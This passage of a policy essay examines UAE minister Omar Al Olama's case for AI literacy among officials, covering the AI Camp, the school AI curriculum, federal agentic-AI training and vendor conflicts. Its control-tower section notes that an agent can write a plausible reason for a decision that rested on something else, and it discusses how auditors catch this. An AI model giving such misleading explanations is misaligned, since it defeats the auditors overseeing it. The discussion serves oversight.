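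The Davos panel was another case of closeness to industry. GZERO Media's *How is the world tackling AI, Davos' hottest topic?* lists Microsoft's Brad Smith among the speakers, and Microsoft was GZERO's partner for the event. This does not show that any company shaped Al Olama's views, but a minister in his position has reasons to prefer light rules, and AI training would not remove those reasons.

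A good reply in Al Olama's defence is that training can reduce officials' dependence on industry. Officials who know nothing about AI have to believe what companies tell them, but training can teach them to read test results and argue with vendors. The reply is weaker when companies also teach the officials, as some do in the UAE.

### Learning without waiting

In October 2023, Al Olama asked, "Can we wait 20 years to govern AI?" and answered that it would be too late. His answer is hard to reconcile with GZERO's headline. If officials had to finish learning before they made rules, they would never make any, because the subject keeps changing. The first cohort of the AI Program graduated in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and much of what its members most need to know about AI today did not exist then.

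Both positions make sense if officials must understand AI only well enough for the particular rule they are making. It takes little technical knowledge to decide that a machine may not launch a missile by itself, but a lot to decide how a hospital should test software that reads X-rays. A government can adopt the first rule now while its officials study for the second. Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents or keep records of what an AI system did, also help officials learn.

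Al Olama's statements fit this reading. In the essay he wants warnings about AI to serve as "malleable guardrails", which implies rules that change as governments learn. At the UN meeting in July 2026 he said that the UAE develops its governance in parallel with the technology, according to Al Bayan. This approach risks making temporary rules permanent, because tightening the rules for a system becomes expensive once ministries and companies have built services around it. A government that regulates this way should therefore set a review date at the start.

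A harder problem is that Al Olama applies the argument much more to regulating AI than to using it. In the same speech he promoted the National Agentic AI Project, which has a two-year deadline. If ignorance of AI is dangerous in people who regulate it, it is also dangerous in people who use it to run public services, and two years is not long to train them.

Supervision is at least part of his answer. In October 2026 he said that the federal government has a "control tower" for its AI agents, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm (October 2026) reported. It records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and both AI systems and employees can continually audit the records. The employees' audits will be useful only if they can recognize a bad decision. This may be the strongest practical argument for AI literacy in the UAE, though these officials would be supervising the government's own systems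 rather than regulating anyone else's.

### Light rules and limits on weapons, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 Al Olama called himself "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" but warned governments not to overdo it (Abbas, 2025, *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*). Abbas paraphrases him as saying that the UAE wanted to be a hub for accelerating AI rather than regulating it. Al Olama's historical example this time was the British car industry in the 1800s. He presumably meant the 1865 law that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. That law existed, so it is a better example than the Ottoman ban.

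He sounded less certain on a podcast reported around January 2026. He said people will hand many decisions to machines, and added, "I don't know if that's a positive thing". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth* also reports his view that people should know about many subjects, because AI will beat them at narrow specialties. His advice was for young people, but it would also suit regulators, who have to connect what they learn about AI with law, budgets and the habits of the industry they supervise.

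At the UN in July 2026, Al Olama asked governments to govern the effects of AI rather than concentrate on models. This was a more diplomatic version of his 2023 remark that nobody can govern AI as such. He also wanted access to technology and infrastructure to be a priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). Al Bayan's account of the speech does not mention the education of officials, which had been his point at Davos.

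On 8 October 2026, Al Olama said that the UAE would not slow down AI and called its position balanced, Al Bayan (October 2026) reported. Within a week, he called for clear controls to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or to launch missiles and warheads, according to Emarat Al Youm. He urged countries to move from discussion to action, with clear commitments and fixed dates, arguing in part that without international agreement, accidents could destroy public trust in AI. Later that month, he told a Dubai conference that AI would disrupt the public and private sectors, according to Abigael.

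These positions are compatible, because since 2023 Al Olama has favoured light rules for most uses of AI and strict ones for a few. At Gitex he had already named AI weapons and deepfakes as dangers. The call for limits on weapons also shows that someone who knows AI well and wants more of it can still ask for a ban.

He did not get the firm commitments he wanted. In November 2026, countries at UN talks agreed to develop regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia's opposition is hard to blame on ignorance. The country has its own arms industry and military interests, and better-trained officials would probably have defended them just as firmly.

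## Training for every pupil and federal employee, 2025 to 2026

Al Olama's argument is about officials, but his office has taught far more people at the AI Camp than in the AI Program. The camp, which is voluntary, was his office's main way of reaching students for seven years. Other parts of the government lead the two much larger efforts that followed: an AI subject in every public school and a program for more than 80,000 federal employees.

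### The AI Camp

The first camp, in the summer of 2018, was for school and university students, and many of its teachers came from companies. IBM taught algorithms, SAP taught how to manage large amounts of data, and the ride-hailing company Careem explained how AI might change transport. These sessions took place in Dubai. A second phase, with government bodies as partners, was to cover the rest of the country, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE AI camp attracts over 600 Emirati students* (2018).

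Accounts of that summer say the camp reached either over 600 people or over 5,000. The first figure counts the Emirati students who attended in the first month. The second began as an August forecast of how many students would benefit from all the camp's programs with its 18 partners. The forecast may have come true, since the second phase was nationwide, but it doesn't show how many students actually attended.

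The organizers also published attendance figures for five of the sessions, which add up to 1,483. The average student therefore attended at least two sessions, so adding up session attendance would more than double the number of participants. It is unclear whether the camp's later totals count individual students or add up session attendance.

Sources also conflict over the figure of 34,000 participants. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI Camp attracts 34,000 participants* attributes all of them to the seventh edition, in 2025. The official text on Zawya counts them "since its launch", which must be right, because Gulf Today had already reported over 30,000 participants for the first five editions together. Middle East AI News' *Eighth UAE AI Camp opens next week* (2026) also gives 34,000 as the total for all seven editions.

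If the totals are roughly correct, the camp's average attendance fell from about 6,000 participants in each of the first five editions to about 2,000 in each of the next two. Both totals are rounded, so the real drop could be smaller, and online sessions during the pandemic may have inflated the early numbers. The camp has also become shorter, going from five weeks in the sixth edition to about a month in the seventh and less than two weeks in the eighth (17 to 29 August 2026).

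The camp now caters to a wider range of people. By the seventh edition it had sessions for small children, parents, young professionals and programmers, and the eighth added small business owners. The seventh offered more than 70 sessions, nine of them online. Children used robot kits with cameras and sensors to see how a machine responds to what is in front of it. In 2026 the workshops covered fraud detection, passwords, how AI models learn from data, AI in legal compliance, and the difference between generative and agentic AI. A hackathon dealt with the future of transport.

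An afternoon workshop of this kind can make people curious and teach them one useful habit, such as checking who really sent a message, but it cannot do much more. The camp also attracts people who are already interested, or whose parents are, whereas a compulsory school subject reaches pupils regardless of interest.

### AI lessons in public schools

Sheikh Mohammed announced on 4 May 2025 that the government had approved an AI curriculum for public schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, starting in the 2025-26 school year. Hit 96.7 (2025) reported that he wanted children to understand AI's data, algorithms, applications and risks, and its "connection to society and life". The announcement did not include private schools, which teach most of the country's foreign children.

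The Ministry of Education created the subject with four partners: the Emirati technology companies Presight (part of the AI group G42) and AI71, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and Emirates College for Advanced Education. The official announcement, in Aletihad's *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025), quotes the education minister, Sarah Al Amiri, and does not mention Al Olama. He had promised in 2017 to work with the education authorities on such lessons and may have argued for them in the Cabinet, but there is no good reason to credit his office with the curriculum.

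The subject has seven areas:

- foundational concepts
- data and algorithms
- use of software
- ethical awareness
- real-world applications
- innovation and project design
- policies and community engagement

Kindergarten children learn about AI through stories and play. In the first years of school, pupils compare machines with humans. In Cycle 2, roughly grades 5 to 8, they design and evaluate AI systems and learn about bias. A class could, for example, train a program to recognize fruit using only pictures of red apples, and then see it fail to recognize a green one. The pupils would learn that the choice of examples caused the failure. The oldest pupils practise writing instructions for AI systems and work through simulated situations from working life.

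The school curriculum is much closer to AI literacy than the programming lessons Al Olama planned in 2017. Ethics makes up a quarter of it, according to Rasheed's *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum in new academic year*. Policy is one of its seven areas, whereas the AI Program's ten objectives for officials do not include making rules.

The subject gets little time, however. Pupils in Cycles 1 and 2 have one lesson every two weeks, and those in Cycle 3 have one a week. In a school year of about 36 weeks, a ten-year-old would get 18 lessons, of which four or five would be about ethics. The ministry added no class hours, so the lessons take time from the existing Computing, Creative Design and Innovation course. Some of that course's older content must have been shortened or cut. Trading some computing for AI could be reasonable, but pupils who know less about ordinary programs may find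 it harder to understand how a system that learns is different.

About 1,000 teachers teach the subject. Rasheed describes them both as the same teachers who already taught the computing course and as specialists who had completed advanced programs, so most are probably computing teachers with some extra training. Middle East AI News reports that 25,000 teachers received some instruction in AI in seven weeks, a pace that suggests a short introduction. The ministry supplies lesson plans and activities, which should help teachers who know only slightly more than their pupils.

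Pupils complete practical projects in AI instead of written exams, and the ministry grouped the subject with art, music and physical education, Rasheed explains in *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum without exams*. Projects suit the subject because a pupil can memorize a definition of bias without being able to spot an example. But pupils and schools tend to put more effort into subjects with exams. Pupils can also easily have a chatbot do their projects, so teachers have to ask them to explain their choices, which takes time from a class that meets only once a fortnight.

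A ministry committee monitors the teaching. Without exam results, it will have to judge how well the subject is taught by visiting lessons and looking at projects. It could learn more by giving pupils an unfamiliar AI system with a known fault and seeing how many find the fault.

### A program for 80,000 federal employees

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced the two-year goal behind the National Agentic AI Project. Officials describe the goal differently. In October, Al Olama spoke of 50% of federal government services, according to Emarat Al Youm, while other statements also include operations, procedures or whole "sectors". The deadline is also uncertain, because two years from the announcement would be April 2028, but Al Olama was still talking about the next two years in October, and Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai, said "within two years" in late November.

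The goal covers policy work as well as counter services, so some of the officials who write the country's rules will be expected to use agents to do it. In August the project's national committee held a workshop for over 100 federal officials on using agents in strategy, foresight and policy, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

The Cabinet approved a government strategy for agentic AI on 25 November 2026, at a meeting covered in The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). One of the strategy's targets is to train 80,000 federal employees. Al Bayan (September 2026) had already reported the same target on 3 September, when the first group of trainers began their course. The Cabinet may have approved the training program separately before then, but the date is unclear.

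The plan relies on 1,000 Emirati trainers from 50 ministries and other federal bodies, in four groups of 250. Each group trains for 60 hours over three months. The course covers technical skills, teaching skills and practical projects in the trainers' own organizations. Its topics include designing, building and governing agents. The trainers then teach their colleagues.

Each trainer would have to teach about 80 people, or four classes of 20, which is manageable alongside another job. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because many departments will be introducing agents before most of their staff have had a class, unless the groups overlap or companies do more of the teaching. If the four groups train one after another, the last will finish around September 2027, about seven months before the earlier possible deadline.

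The trainers' 60 hours are about ten full days, compared with 25 days of classes in the AI Program. Al Bayan's report gives no length for the courses for ordinary employees. The aim is to make them "experts" in using agentic AI, but most of them do not need to be. A clerk who uses an agent to sort applications needs to know what it may do, how it tends to fail and how to stop it. A good short course could teach this, and the government would do better to promise such a course than 80,000 experts.

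Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the project's national committee. Ohood Al Roumi, the minister of state for government development and the future, chairs the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources, which runs the trainers' course. Al Olama has promoted the project, but the program for 80,000 employees is not his office's work. The program gives ordinary staff the planned course that the 2018 strategy lacked.

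The strategy's other targets could make the training harder to apply. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists targets of cutting the time needed to complete government operations by at least 50% and improving the quality and accuracy of government output by 90%. The accuracy target is hard to interpret, because an office that is already right 95% of the time cannot become 90% more accurate, though it could make 90% fewer errors. The time target is clear, but it gives managers a reason to treat every human check as a delay, and employees trained to question an agent's decisions need managers who allow them time to do so.

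### The control tower

In June 2026, outside experts wanted governance of the government's AI agents to move beyond policy documents to "operational controls", according to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026). The "control tower" that Al Olama described in October is one such control. According to Sky News Arabia, this was the first time the government had disclosed the system.

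AI systems and employees audit the tower's records to detect when an agent deviates from the path the government set for it. Al Olama did not describe the technical design in the published accounts, but an example shows the purpose of such records. An agent renewing a business licence might read the application, look up the owner's file, calculate a fee and issue the licence. If the fee is wrong, a good record lets an auditor see whether the agent opened the wrong file, applied an old price or made up a number.

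To do this well, the auditor first has to know the licensing rules, because an agent can follow every technical instruction and still charge someone an unlawful fee. Experienced licensing staff have an advantage over AI specialists here. The auditor also has to know what the agent is permitted to do, because an agent that reads a tax file to check an address may get the right answer in a way nobody authorized.

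Auditors need to take particular care with the agent's explanations, because a language model can write a sensible reason for a decision that depended on something else. An auditor who has not learned this will tend to approve any decision with a well-written reason. A better check is to change one detail of the application, such as the owner's nationality, run it again and see whether the result changes when it should not.

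Auditors also need some statistics. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one case out of 200 would make 500 of them a year if it handled 100,000 cases. An employee who checks 300 of those cases at random would find one or two mistakes on average, but has about a 22% chance of finding none. A clean sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

People cannot read every record, so AI systems have to do much of the auditing. They can compare thousands of fees with the official price list in seconds. But if the auditing system uses the same model as the agent, it may misread a rule in the same way and approve the error. Employees should also check cases the AI auditor has passed. The government could measure how well this works by planting known errors in the records and counting how many the staff and the AI each catch.

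The published topics of the trainers' course include governance and agent design, which would help with some of this, but auditing is not listed. It is also unclear who the auditing employees are, whether they can stop an agent, and which body runs the control tower. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority would be an obvious choice to run it.

The control tower is a way for the government to check itself, whoever runs it. Independent state auditors would need the same skills and access to the records. *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) draws on the Swiss Federal Audit Office's use of agentic AI and argues that public auditors can no longer treat the technology as far off.

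### Companies that teach and sell

On 27 November 2026, the government announced nine companies that will help train federal employees. They are Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, AI71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). The companies will provide courses, labs and workshops, and the program will have a digital learning platform that uses agentic AI.

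On the same day, the government named the first 17 partners of FedAI, its shared platform for agentic AI. FedAI gives government bodies access to models and other AI products, and lets them build and run agents on government-controlled infrastructure, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud among the 17. So at least three of the nine companies that train officials are also partners in the platform that supplies those officials' systems.

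Companies, including Microsoft, have taught at the AI Camp since 2018. A company may win some future customers by giving students a free afternoon's lesson, but it has a much more direct interest in teaching federal employees, because they will help choose products, write contracts and report faults.

There is still a good case for the arrangement. Al Gergawi said that it gives employees access to the industry's expertise, and the companies know their own products best. An employee who will work with a Microsoft agent should learn from someone who knows its settings and recent changes. The companies can also teach far more officials than the AI Program can. Because nine companies are involved, no single one controls what officials learn.

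Competition among the nine companies solves only part of the problem. Google may be happy to explain the weaknesses of a Microsoft product, but all nine gain if the government uses more AI. None has much reason to teach an official that a simple form would work better than an agent, or that a department should cancel a project. Vendor training also tends to make people comfortable with one set of tools, which makes switching later more expensive, even when another product is better.

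The conflict is most serious for the employees who audit agents. If they learn how a system fails only from the company that sells it, they will look for the failures the company knows about and is willing to discuss, and will remain unaware of some of the most important ones.

The trainers' course is a partial remedy. Its partners include Microsoft, Presight and Inception, but also the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the US-based Society for Human Resource Management and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. The 1,000 trainers are also government employees, so they can leave out any sales pitch and add examples of what went wrong in their own departments. The government could go further and let the companies teach people how to operate their products, while the university or government specialists teach purchasing and auditing. It could also publish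 the contracts, which would show whether a company that trains officials gets any advantage when it later sells to them.
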